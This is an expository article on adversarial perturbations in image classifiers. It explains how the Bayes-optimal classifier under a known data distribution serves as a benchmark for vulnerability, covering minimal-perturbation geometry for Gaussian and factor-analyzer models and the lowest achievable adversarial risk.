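# Optimal adversarial perturbations under a known data distribution as a benchmark for classifier vulnerability

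## Adversarial perturbations and what a known distribution adds

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier change its decision. In the best-known cases, someone alters a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a neural network that had labelled it correctly gives it a different label. The size of the smallest change that works is a common measure of a classifier's vulnerability. This measure is ambiguous because a small value can come from the data as well as from the classifier. When researchers know exactly which probability distribution produced the data, they can work out the best possible classifier, find the smallest change that alters its decision, and use the size of that change as a benchmark for a trained network.

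### Classifiers, norms and the smallest change

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for greyscale or three for colour. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is therefore a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where two regions meet.

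A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length over all pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, shifting every value of the 224 × 224 image by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 by both measures, so it is the smaller change in ℓ2 but much the larger in ℓ∞.

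For a classifier f and an input x, the minimal perturbation is the solution r of a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

Geometrically, r runs from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average its length over the data distribution to get one robustness figure for the whole classifier. (Some papers, *DeepFool* (2015) among them, reserve the term "adversarial perturbation" for this smallest change.)

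When the decision boundary is flat, a formula gives the size of the smallest perturbation. A linear classifier takes the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and the ℓ2 distance from x to its boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. For the ℓ∞ distance, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights instead. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so researchers search for r numerically. These attacks find a perturbation that changes the predicted class, but it may not be the smallest one. A published "minimal perturbation" for a deep network is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and a better attack may lower it.

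*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) exposed the problem in deep image networks by searching for small perturbations. The search minimised the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation r while requiring that the network assign a chosen wrong label and that pixel values stay valid. For every network and sample they tried, the researchers found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Networks trained on entirely different examples also misclassified many of these images.

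Random noise seldom has this effect. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. An attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to five times as large as the successful attack. At least one random perturbation changed the predicted class for only about 2.6% of the images.

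More than a decade of defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 such models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% once an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so the added robustness comes with lower accuracy on them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best model's accuracy falls from 79.7% to 62.3% when the attacker may shift each pixel value by at most 4/255.

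### One measurement, two causes

Suppose an attack flips a classifier's prediction with a change of ℓ2 length 0.1. We can't tell from that length alone whether something is wrong with the classifier, as two small examples show.

In the first, each input has two coordinates. Class A is centred on (0.1, 0) and class B on (−0.1, 0), with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each coordinate. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centres, and a typical input lies 0.1 from it. This small distance comes from the data, since the centres are only 0.2 apart and no accurate rule can leave much more room on both sides.

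If the centres move out to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the noise stays the same, a typical input lies a full unit from the halfway line. But training might settle on a tilted rule that answers A whenever 0.1 times the first coordinate plus the second coordinate is positive. This rule errs about once in three million inputs, so no ordinary test set would expose it. Yet a typical input again lies only 0.1 from the boundary, and an attacker can cross it by slightly changing the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class. The fault here lies in the learning, although both cases give the same minimal perturbation and the same accuracy.

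The central question in Richardson and Weiss's *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020) is why convolutional networks, then the standard architecture for images, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Either the data distribution makes even the best classifier brittle, or the best classifier is robust and training fails to find it.

An example by Fawzi and colleagues looks a little more like a vision problem. Each image shows one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can reach zero error by adding up all the brightness and ignoring the direction of the line. In a 2 × 2 image with a = 0.05, a change of ℓ2 length 0.1 is enough to change its decision, and no linear classifier with zero error is more robust. A more robust classifier is possible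 on the same data, because the two kinds of image lie about 1.43 apart. A classifier that matched each input to the nearest original image would withstand any change shorter than 0.71.

### The Bayes-optimal classifier

These diagnoses were possible only because the source of the data was fully specified. A known distribution gives each class a prior, which is the share of all inputs that belong to the class, and a density p(x), which is the relative likelihood that the class produces the input x. The Bayes-optimal classifier multiplies the two for each class and picks the class with the largest product.

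Suppose that at some input the density of class 1 is 0.5 and the density of class 2 is 0.2. With equal priors, the rule picks class 1, which is correct with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If class 2 is four times as common, the products of prior and density are 0.1 for class 1 and 0.16 for class 2, so the rule picks class 2. No classifier has higher accuracy, because this rule chooses the most probable label at every input. Its decision boundary is the set of points where the two largest products are equal. With two classes and equal priors, these are the points where the densities are equal.

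The Bayes-optimal classifier is not unique when the data leave part of the space empty, because accuracy does not constrain a classifier where data never occur. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives an example with two classes on a single line through a high-dimensional space. A boundary tilted steeply toward that line labels every possible data point correctly, so it is Bayes-optimal, yet tiny steps off the line still flip the label. For the benchmark to have a definite value, the densities must be positive everywhere, which a little Gaussian noise in every direction guarantees. That noise makes the halfway line the unique best rule in the two-coordinate examples above.

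### What counts as a successful attack

In the minimisation above, an attack succeeds when the prediction changes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three criteria for success in use. Here, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

- Prediction change: the label that the classifier gives x′ differs from the label it gave x.
- Corrupted instance: the label it gives x′ differs from the true label of x.
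- Error region: the label it gives x′ differs from the true label of x′.

They can disagree on very simple inputs. Suppose an image counts as "bright" if its average brightness exceeds 0.5, but a slightly faulty classifier uses a threshold of 0.6.

| Original brightness | Changed brightness | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | success | success | success |
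| 0.65 | 0.45 | success | success | failure |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | success | failure | failure |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | failure | success | failure |

In the second row, the attacker has turned a bright image into a dark one, and the classifier correctly calls it dark. In the third row, the attack has corrected the classifier's mistake.

A classifier can seem much more robust when an attack must change its prediction than when it must cause an error. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the learned list has 20 bits and the true one has 2, an attacker given uniformly random inputs must flip about 10 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 3 to cause an error.

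All three criteria agree if the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. Imperceptible changes to photographs roughly meet these conditions. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region criterion, arguing that only it guarantees a mistake. It is hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, changed inputs usually come without labels. A known distribution removes this obstacle because it lets us compute the most probable class of x′.

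The error-region criterion is awkward for a benchmark, though. If the true label is defined as the most probable class, the Bayes-optimal classifier never errs, so no attack of any size can succeed against it, and its minimal perturbation is infinite even where the classes nearly touch. Counting prediction changes avoids this by measuring the distance to the optimal boundary, which is finite. Richardson and Weiss base their comparisons on this distance, but they give a simpler reason for counting prediction changes, calling it the most common and practical criterion.

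### Two reference points

This distance, the smallest perturbation that changes the Bayes-optimal classifier's decision at a given input, is the first of two standards of comparison used from here on. Suppose a change of size 0.1 flips a trained network's decision at an input where the optimal classifier's decision flips only under a change of size 1. Then the optimal classifier is at least as accurate as the network and much harder to flip at that input, so the network's weakness there is not an unavoidable result of the data distribution.

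Even if the optimal classifier's labels are easy to flip, a less accurate classifier may be more robust, because the Bayes-optimal classifier maximises only accuracy on unaltered inputs. Comparing classifiers requires a measure that counts both errors and fragility. Distance to the decision boundary alone is not enough, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary and never flips.

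Adversarial risk does this. It is the share of inputs that a classifier f gets wrong after an attacker has changed each by at most a budget ε:

R(f, ε) = Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ],

where y is the original label, as in the corrupted-instance criterion. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. The second standard is the lowest value of R(f, ε) that any classifier whatever can reach. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, mention a population of 95% dogs and 5% cats: always answering "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5% at every budget. An accurate classifier whose boundary passes close to many of the dogs can do worse than that.

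The rule with the lowest adversarial risk is not always the Bayes-optimal one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two for a pair of Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions. The rules are the same when the classes are equally common and ε is less than half the distance between the class means, but they differ when one class is more common than the other.

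### Inevitable or avoidable

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations can be avoided. Some think it is unavoidable in high dimensions, or at least when training data are limited, while others blame current networks and training methods and think better ones could avoid it.

The geometric argument that adversarial examples are inevitable starts from concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that holds a substantial share of it, so even a modest region of errors is close to almost all inputs. For inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that changing about 1.17√n bits can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. At n = 10,000 that is 117 bits, little more than 1% of the string. They also state that such distributions do not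 cover images.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They also prove that a robust classifier exists if every class is concentrated in a small region and these regions are well separated. Their proof gives no general way to find that classifier, so a distribution can permit robustness that no training method achieves.

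Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes that image classes occupy at several resolutions. The volumes shrank at least exponentially with dimension, which makes one of the main inevitability bounds vacuous for these images. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. For one undefended classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to flip 90% of the images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. This drop depends partly on the measure used, because the larger images have 39 times as many values, and the ℓ2 length of the change roughly doubled. The team leaves open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks. The class densities of seed photographs are unknown, so neither reference point could be used to settle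 the question.

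## The smallest change that flips the optimal classifier

Once the density of each class is available, finding the smallest change that flips the optimal classifier is a problem in geometry. Take two classes with equal priors and densities p₁ and p₂. The log-likelihood ratio

L(x) = log p₁(x) − log p₂(x)

is positive where the Bayes-optimal classifier picks class 1 and negative where it picks class 2, so the decision boundary is the set where L(x) = 0. The minimal perturbation at x is the shortest r for which L(x + r) = 0. How hard it is to find depends on the shape of the boundary. For a flat boundary there is a formula, and for a quadratic one the problem comes down to an equation in one unknown. The boundary between two mixtures of Gaussians usually requires a numerical search.

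### Two Gaussians with equal, spherical spread

The Gaussian N(μ, σ²I) scatters inputs around a mean μ with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Its log-density at x is −‖x − μ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where ‖·‖ without a subscript is the ℓ2 norm. If both classes have the same σ, the constants cancel in L, and so do the terms in ‖x‖²:

L(x) = (‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖²) / (2σ²) = w·(x − m) / σ².

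Here w = μ₁ − μ₂, and m is the midpoint between the means μ₁ and μ₂. The boundary is the flat surface through m perpendicular to w. Its position does not depend on σ.

To reach this surface from x, a change must alter w·x by |w·(x − m)|. A change of ℓ2 length ε can alter w·x by at most ε‖w‖₂, which happens when it points along w. A change of ℓ∞ size ε can alter it by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w. The attacker achieves this by shifting every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w. The familiar distance formulas for a linear classifier follow:

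ℓ2 distance = |w·(x − m)| / ‖w‖₂ and ℓ∞ distance = |w·(x − m)| / ‖w‖₁.

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) proves that, for any norm, the denominator is the largest value of w·v over all v of norm 1.

Suppose the means are 6 apart and σ = 0.5. Spherical noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the ℓ2 distance of a random input from the boundary, counted as negative if the input falls on the wrong side, has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. These figures don't depend on the number of dimensions.

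*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives the matching error rates. If the means are a distance D apart, the optimal rule errs with probability Φ(−D/2σ), about one in a billion here, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. If an attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, the error rate rises to Φ((2ε − D)/2σ), which is 2.3% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 3. Unequal priors hardly matter in this example. If one class is four times as common as the other, the boundary moves toward the rarer class by σ² log 4 / D, or about 0.06.

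Richardson and Weiss state a theorem for this case. If σ is much smaller than D, the optimal classifier withstands any change shorter than D/2 at almost all points. Strictly, this holds only in the limit as σ approaches zero. With σ = 0.5, half of all inputs lie less than 3 from the boundary, and 99% lie more than 1.8 from it. As σ shrinks, the 1.8 figure rises toward 3.

### Absolute length and change per pixel

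Richardson and Weiss stress that their theorems do not depend on the dimension of the input, but this is true only of absolute ℓ2 length. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values. A change of length 3, spread evenly over all the values, alters each by 3/√49,152, or about 0.014. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is three or four of the usual 255 steps. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a single image has a length of about 111, which is about 37 times the length of the attack.

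For the change per pixel to stay the same as resolution rises, the distance between the means has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. This is roughly true of two pictures of real objects, since doubling the height and width gives four times as many values with similar differences. To illustrate their theorem, Richardson and Weiss use two photographs of faces as the means, in 49,152 dimensions. An attacker has to make large, visible changes to fool the optimal classifier in this example. The theorem alone does not imply this, because the size of the changes also depends on how different the two faces are.

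The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary depends on how the difference between the means is spread over the pixels. If all 49,152 values contribute equally to an ℓ2 distance of 6 between the means, a typical input lies 0.014 from the boundary in ℓ∞. If the means differ in just 36 values, each by the full range from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between them is still 6, but a typical input lies 0.5 from the boundary in ℓ∞.

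### Unequal noise and curved boundaries

Real data are noisier in some directions than in others. A covariance matrix Σ records the variance in every direction, and the Gaussian N(μ, Σ) has ellipsoidal contours. If both classes share the same Σ, the boundary is still flat, but its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) (*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, 2021). Coordinates with little noise therefore receive large weights.

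This can bring the boundary close to the data even when the means are far apart. Suppose the means differ by 6 in one coordinate, where the noise has standard deviation 2, and by 0.2 in another, where it has standard deviation 0.01. The weights are 1.5 and 2,000, so the boundary runs almost parallel to the first axis, and a typical input lies 0.10 from it. The minimal perturbation is about thirty times smaller than in the previous example, where the means are equally far apart.

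If the covariances differ, L is a quadratic function:

L(z) = ½ zᵀMz + b·z + c, with M = Σ₂⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹ and b = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₂⁻¹μ₂.

The constant c contains all the terms that do not involve z. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) lists the shapes that the boundary L(z) = 0 can take, depending on the two covariances: a plane, a pair of planes, a sphere, an ellipsoid, a paraboloid or a hyperboloid.

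To find the nearest boundary point in ℓ2, imagine a sphere growing around x until it first touches the boundary. Where they touch, the two surfaces share a tangent plane, so the radius meets the boundary at a right angle. The gradient of L is also perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest change therefore satisfies

r = −λ ∇L(x + r)

for some number λ. The gradient in this condition is the one at the point where r lands. On a curved boundary it generally differs from the gradient at x, so an attacker who simply follows the initial gradient in a straight line can miss the shortest route.

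For a quadratic L, the condition gives the landing point z = x + r explicitly in terms of λ. In coordinates aligned with the eigenvectors of M, where mᵢ are the eigenvalues,

zᵢ = (xᵢ − λbᵢ) / (1 + λmᵢ).

Substituting this into L(z) = 0 leaves one equation in λ, however many coordinates there are. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016), a chemistry paper, solves the ellipsoidal case this way with Newton's method. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) derives a quartic equation for one family of hyperbolic surfaces.

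The equation can have several solutions, and some give boundary points that are not the nearest. By a test in Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a solution gives the nearest point if none of the factors 1 + λmᵢ is negative. The function ½‖z − x‖² + λL(z) is then convex, so the solution minimises it over the whole space. On the boundary, L is zero and the function equals half the squared distance from x, so no other boundary point can be closer. For neural networks, Singla and Feizi could only bound the curvature, and the test succeeded less often. It identified the nearest boundary point for 44% of inputs to a two-layer network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, and for 20% with four layers.

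The quadratic case is much harder in ℓ∞. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a successful change or certifies that none of size δ exists. The change it finds may be larger than δ by a factor of order √log n, where n is the number of coordinates. Flat boundaries have no such loss. The difficulty of the quadratic case in ℓ∞ is one reason to use ℓ2 for the benchmark.

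### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Photographs of one kind of object do not form a single ellipsoidal cloud. Richardson and Weiss assume that they lie near a curved surface of low dimension in pixel space, and they model it with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). A single factor analyzer generates an input as

x = μ + Az + η.

Here z is a short list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, called factors. The matrix A has one column per factor, and η is independent noise in every pixel. If the noise variances form the diagonal matrix D, then x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance AAᵀ + D. Geometrically, each analyzer is a flat sheet through μ with a little thickness. The mixture combines many sheets with weights πₖ:

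p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, AₖAₖᵀ + Dₖ).

Many small flat pieces can approximate a curved surface. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes this as a local linear approximation to a nonlinear manifold.

The model is also practical for whole images. In 49,152 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix has 1.2 billion separate entries, but with ten factors A and D together have about 540,000. The determinant in the Gaussian formula reduces to that of a 10 × 10 matrix, an identity that *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses to fit such models to images. A computer can therefore evaluate both class densities and the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly. Richardson and Weiss used this to build synthetic image datasets whose optimal classifier they could attack.

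### Searching for the nearest boundary point

The boundary between two mixtures has no convenient equation, because log p is now the logarithm of a sum. The gradient of log p is still easy to compute, since it is the average of the components' log-density gradients, weighted by the probability that each component generated the point.

Richardson and Weiss's search starts at x and takes fixed-size steps along the gradient of the difference in log-likelihood between a Gaussian component of the original class and one of the target class. The search stops when it crosses the decision boundary, and the distance from x to the stopping point estimates the size of the minimal perturbation.

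As with any attack, this estimate is only an upper bound. The path may bend, it may lead to a component that is not the best target, and the last step may overshoot. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reduces such errors for neural networks. At each step it replaces the boundary with a flat approximation and moves toward a point on that approximation, with a bias toward the original input. Each time it finds an adversarial example, it moves one-tenth of the way back toward the original input and tries again. Croce and Hein also found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum perturbation.

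A common precaution is to run several attacks and keep the shortest successful change for each input. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build ensembles of attacks this way. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of their searches with a stronger standard attack and got similar lengths. That agreement is reassuring, but both searches could have missed the same shorter change.

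Overestimating a trained network's minimal perturbation makes the network look more robust than it is and narrows its measured gap to the optimal classifier, whereas overestimating the optimal classifier's minimal perturbation widens that gap and could make an unavoidable weakness look like a failure of training. A claim that the optimal classifier is robust therefore needs a proven lower bound on its minimal perturbation.

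### Symmetric mixtures

Richardson and Weiss prove such a bound for symmetric mixtures and the opposite for asymmetric ones. The table lists what each proof assumes. In it, D is the distance between two means and d is the smallest distance between sheets of opposite classes.

| Result | Assumptions | Limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical Gaussians | Same σ in both classes | σ much smaller than D | Almost all points withstand changes shorter than D/2 |
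| Symmetric MFA | Same pixel noise σ in all components; all matrices A have the same singular values; components within a class are well separated | σ → 0 | Almost all points withstand changes shorter than d/2 |
| Asymmetric Gaussians | The wide class has some variance in every direction | Smallest variance of the narrow class → 0 | Almost all points of the narrow class lie arbitrarily close to the boundary |
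| Asymmetric mixtures | Each component of one class faces a much wider one in the other; components within a class are well separated | As for asymmetric Gaussians | Almost all points of the narrow components lie arbitrarily close to the boundary |
| Discrete features | Class 2 gives every combination of features a positive probability | One feature of class 1 takes a single value with probability → 1 | Almost all points of class 1 are one step from the boundary |

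The singular values of A measure how far a sheet's data extend along its main directions. "Well separated" means that at each point, one component of each class accounts for essentially all of that class's density, and that no change shorter than d/2 alters which component that is.

The proof for symmetric mixtures starts with one factor analyzer per class. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −min_z [ ‖x − μ − Az‖²/(2σ²) + ½‖z‖² ] − ½ log det(I + AᵀA/σ²) + constant.

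(Richardson and Weiss's paper prints a minus sign before ½‖z‖², which is a slip.) The determinants are equal because the singular values are, so they cancel in L. Multiplying what remains by 2σ² shows that the optimal rule picks the class with the smaller value of

min_z [ ‖x − μ − Az‖² + σ²‖z‖² ].

As σ goes to zero, the second term vanishes and the rule picks the class whose sheet is nearer. An input from class 1 then lies almost on its own sheet and at least d from the other. A change of length ε alters each distance by at most ε, so the input's own sheet stays nearer if ε is less than d/2.

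For mixtures, Richardson and Weiss use the separation assumptions to apply this argument to the one relevant component in each class, but the conclusion holds without those assumptions. Adding K components with equal weights changes a log-density by at most log K, and multiplying by 2σ² makes that change negligible in the limit. The rule again assigns points to the class with the nearest sheet, and the distance to the nearest of many sheets also changes by at most ε. The same reasoning removes the condition on singular values, leaving equal pixel noise as the assumption that matters.

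If the classes have different noise levels, the rule divides the distance to each class by that class's σ before comparing them. When two parallel sheets are a distance d apart and both noise levels are small, the boundary between them lies dσ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) from the sheet of class 1. This distance is d/2 when the noise levels are equal and d/10 when σ₂ is nine times σ₁.

The distance d between sheets can be much smaller than the distance between means. In the earlier example with weights of 1.5 and 2,000, the means are 6 apart, but the sheets are parallel lines 0.2 apart, and half of that is the 0.10 already found. Two low-dimensional sheets in a high-dimensional space almost never intersect, so d is almost always positive. However, d may understate the separation near the data, because the sheets extend indefinitely and may come closest far from any data.

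The distance from each input to the nearest sheet of the other class is a more useful measure. For a synthetic dataset of male and female faces, Richardson and Weiss found a mean distance of 6.2. Half of that, 3.1, is roughly a lower bound on the mean minimal perturbation when the noise is small. Their gradient search found perturbations with a mean length of about 3, so it probably came close to the true minimum on this dataset.

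When the components are spherical, each sheet shrinks to a point and the limiting rule picks the class of the nearest mean. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) derives efficiently computable lower bounds on the perturbation needed to change the output of such rules. To move x into the region of a wrong mean, an attacker must cross the planes halfway between that mean and each mean of the original class. The distance from x to the farthest of these planes is a lower bound for that wrong mean, and the smallest such bound over all wrong means is a lower bound on the perturbation that changes the class of x.

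### Asymmetric distributions

An accurate optimal classifier can also be fragile, and one dimension is enough to show it. Let class 1 be N(0, 0.01²) and class 2 be N(0, 1). Both have mean zero, and they differ only in spread. Setting the log-densities equal gives

x² (1/0.01² − 1) = 2 log 100,

so the boundary consists of the two points x ≈ ±0.030. The optimal rule picks the narrow class between them and the wide class outside. It misclassifies 0.24% of the narrow class and 2.4% of the wide class, an average error of about 1.3%. No rule is more accurate, yet inputs from the narrow class lie only about 0.022 from the boundary on average.

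Inputs from the wide class lie about 0.77 from the decision boundary. The average distance over both classes is about 0.4, which doesn't show how fragile the narrow class is. Making the narrow class ten times narrower cuts the error to 0.16% and moves the boundary in to ±0.0037, so the classifier becomes both more accurate and more fragile.

Richardson and Weiss extend this to Gaussians in any number of dimensions. Let t be the coordinate along the direction in which class 1 varies least, with mean t₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let s be all the other coordinates. Class 2 has mean t₂ and standard deviation σ₂ in the same direction. Because t and s are independent in class 1, the boundary satisfies

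(t − t₁)²/σ₁² − (t − t₂)²/σ₂² = 2 log(σ₂/σ₁) + 2E,

where E = log p₁(s) − log p₂(s | t) is the evidence for class 1 from the other coordinates. As σ₁ goes to zero, the right-hand side grows only logarithmically, so t − t₁ must shrink almost in proportion to σ₁. Inputs from class 1 also lie within a few σ₁ of t₁. A tiny change along this one direction therefore flips the decision.

The size of the change depends on E, which can be large in high dimensions. Suppose an image has one extra value distributed as in the one-dimensional example, while the rest follow the spherical Gaussians with means 6 apart and σ = 0.5. At the class 1 mean, those other values contribute E = 72. The boundary is then 0.12 away along the extra value, four times farther than when that value stood alone, but still far closer than the 3 an attacker would need without it. If E were 5,000, the boundary would be about 1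 away. The theorem describes the limit as σ₁ vanishes with everything else held constant, and real images may be far from that limit.

In the version for mixtures, almost any point is close to the boundary if every component of one class faces a much wider component in the other. The separation assumption is essential here. Suppose class 1 is an equal mixture of N(0, 0.01²) and N(0, 1), and class 2 is the same mixture shifted to 5. The narrow component of class 1 faces a wide component in class 2, but outside the narrow peak at 0, the wide component of class 1 keeps that class's density higher until about 2.5, where the decision changes. Points in a narrow peak are fragile only if the other class has the higher density just outside it.

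### Discrete features

The same effect can occur without Gaussians. Richardson and Weiss consider inputs whose features have a limited number of levels, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Suppose one feature almost always has the same value in class 1, while every combination of features has positive probability in class 2. If an attacker changes that feature by one level, the new input has almost zero probability under class 1 and a positive probability under class 2, so the optimal classifier switches to class 2. For example, the feature could be a corner pixel that is black in every image of one class and occasionally grey in the other.

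Richardson and Weiss add that the probability under class 1 need not be exactly zero, as long as it is much smaller than the smallest probability that class 2 assigns to any input. This condition is easy to meet in their example, which uses a grid of 10,000 cells. For 28 × 28 images with 256 levels, the smallest probability cannot exceed about 10⁻¹⁸⁸⁸, so no dataset could confirm the condition. If the condition fails, a single pixel may still flip the decision if its evidence outweighs that of all the others.

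Discrete data can also have a robust optimal classifier. Shaeiri and colleagues study two classes, each with a prototype made of +1s and −1s. Each feature of an input matches its class's prototype with the same probability, independently of the others, and the optimal classifier picks the prototype that matches more features. If the prototypes differ in 100 features and the matching probability is 90%, a typical input matches its own prototype on 90 of those 100, so an attacker has to flip about 40 to change the decision.

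## The best robustness any classifier could reach

The rule that is most accurate on unaltered inputs can be far from the most robust. In the one-dimensional example above, the narrow class is N(0, 0.01²), the wide class is N(0, 1), and the Bayes-optimal classifier labels inputs between about −0.030 and 0.030 "narrow". An attacker who can shift each input by up to ε = 0.1 can push every narrow input out of that band, and can push in the roughly 10% of wide inputs that lie within 0.13 of zero. The adversarial risk of the most accurate rule is therefore about 55%, which is worse than the 50% risk of a rule that labels every input "wide".

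### A wider band

Suppose instead that a rule answers "narrow" between −b and b, with b larger than ε. Its adversarial risk is

R = ½ Pr[a narrow input has |x| > b − ε] + ½ Pr[a wide input has |x| < b + ε].

Increasing b protects more of the narrow class and exposes more of the wide class. The two effects balance where

p_narrow(b − ε) = p_wide(b + ε).

When ε = 0, this gives the Bayes-optimal boundary. When ε > 0, the densities must be equal at b − ε and b + ε, the farthest points on each side from which an attacker can reach the boundary. At ε = 0.1, the solution is b ≈ 0.130, and the risk drops from 55% to about 9%.

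| ε | Best band | Its adversarial risk | Its ordinary error | Adversarial risk of the Bayes-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.030 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | ±0.040 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | ±0.130 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 0.5 | ±0.532 | 35% | 20% | 70% |

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that no rule of any shape beats the best band for two Gaussians with the same mean. The optimal robust classifier therefore makes extra errors on unperturbed inputs, and no training method could avoid them without giving up robustness.

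The example also shows that a Bayes-optimal classifier can be fragile when a much more robust classifier exists, even in the limit of Richardson and Weiss's theorem on asymmetric distributions. As the narrow class shrinks to a point, the Bayes-optimal rule's ordinary error goes to zero and its adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 goes to 54%. But the lowest possible adversarial risk in the same limit is only about 8%, half the share of wide-class inputs that lie within 0.2 of zero. The other 46 points of the Bayes-optimal rule's adversarial risk come from eliminating the last bit of ordinary error.

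### Spherical Gaussians

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict for two equally common classes with the same spherical noise, as long as ε is less than half the distance D between the means. The error rate given earlier for the halfway surface is then the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, as Pydi and Jog prove:

R*(ε) = Φ((2ε − D) / 2σ).

With D = 6 and σ = 0.5, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is 16% at ε = 2.5 and 50% at ε = 3. For larger ε, no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer. The halfway rule does worse, with a risk of 84% at ε = 3.5.

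For unequal priors, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the optimal robust classifier for ℓ2 attacks is the ordinary optimal classifier for a different problem, in which each mean has moved a distance ε toward the other. Its boundary is still flat and perpendicular to the line between the means. If one class is k times as common as the other, the boundary lies

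σ² log k / (D − 2ε)

from the midpoint, on the side of the rarer class. For k = 4 in the example above, that distance is 0.06 with no attacker, 0.17 at ε = 2 and 1.7 at ε = 2.9. As the attacker gets stronger, the rule gives up more of the rare class to protect the common one.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out curved or disconnected boundaries. Dobriban and colleagues use the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows by ε in every direction. For each of the two classes, they take the region where any given classifier errs and replace it with a half-space of the same probability, which gains less when the attacker enlarges it. By a standard result on likelihood-ratio tests, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space, so a single flat boundary does at least as well as the original classifier,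 both with and without an attacker.

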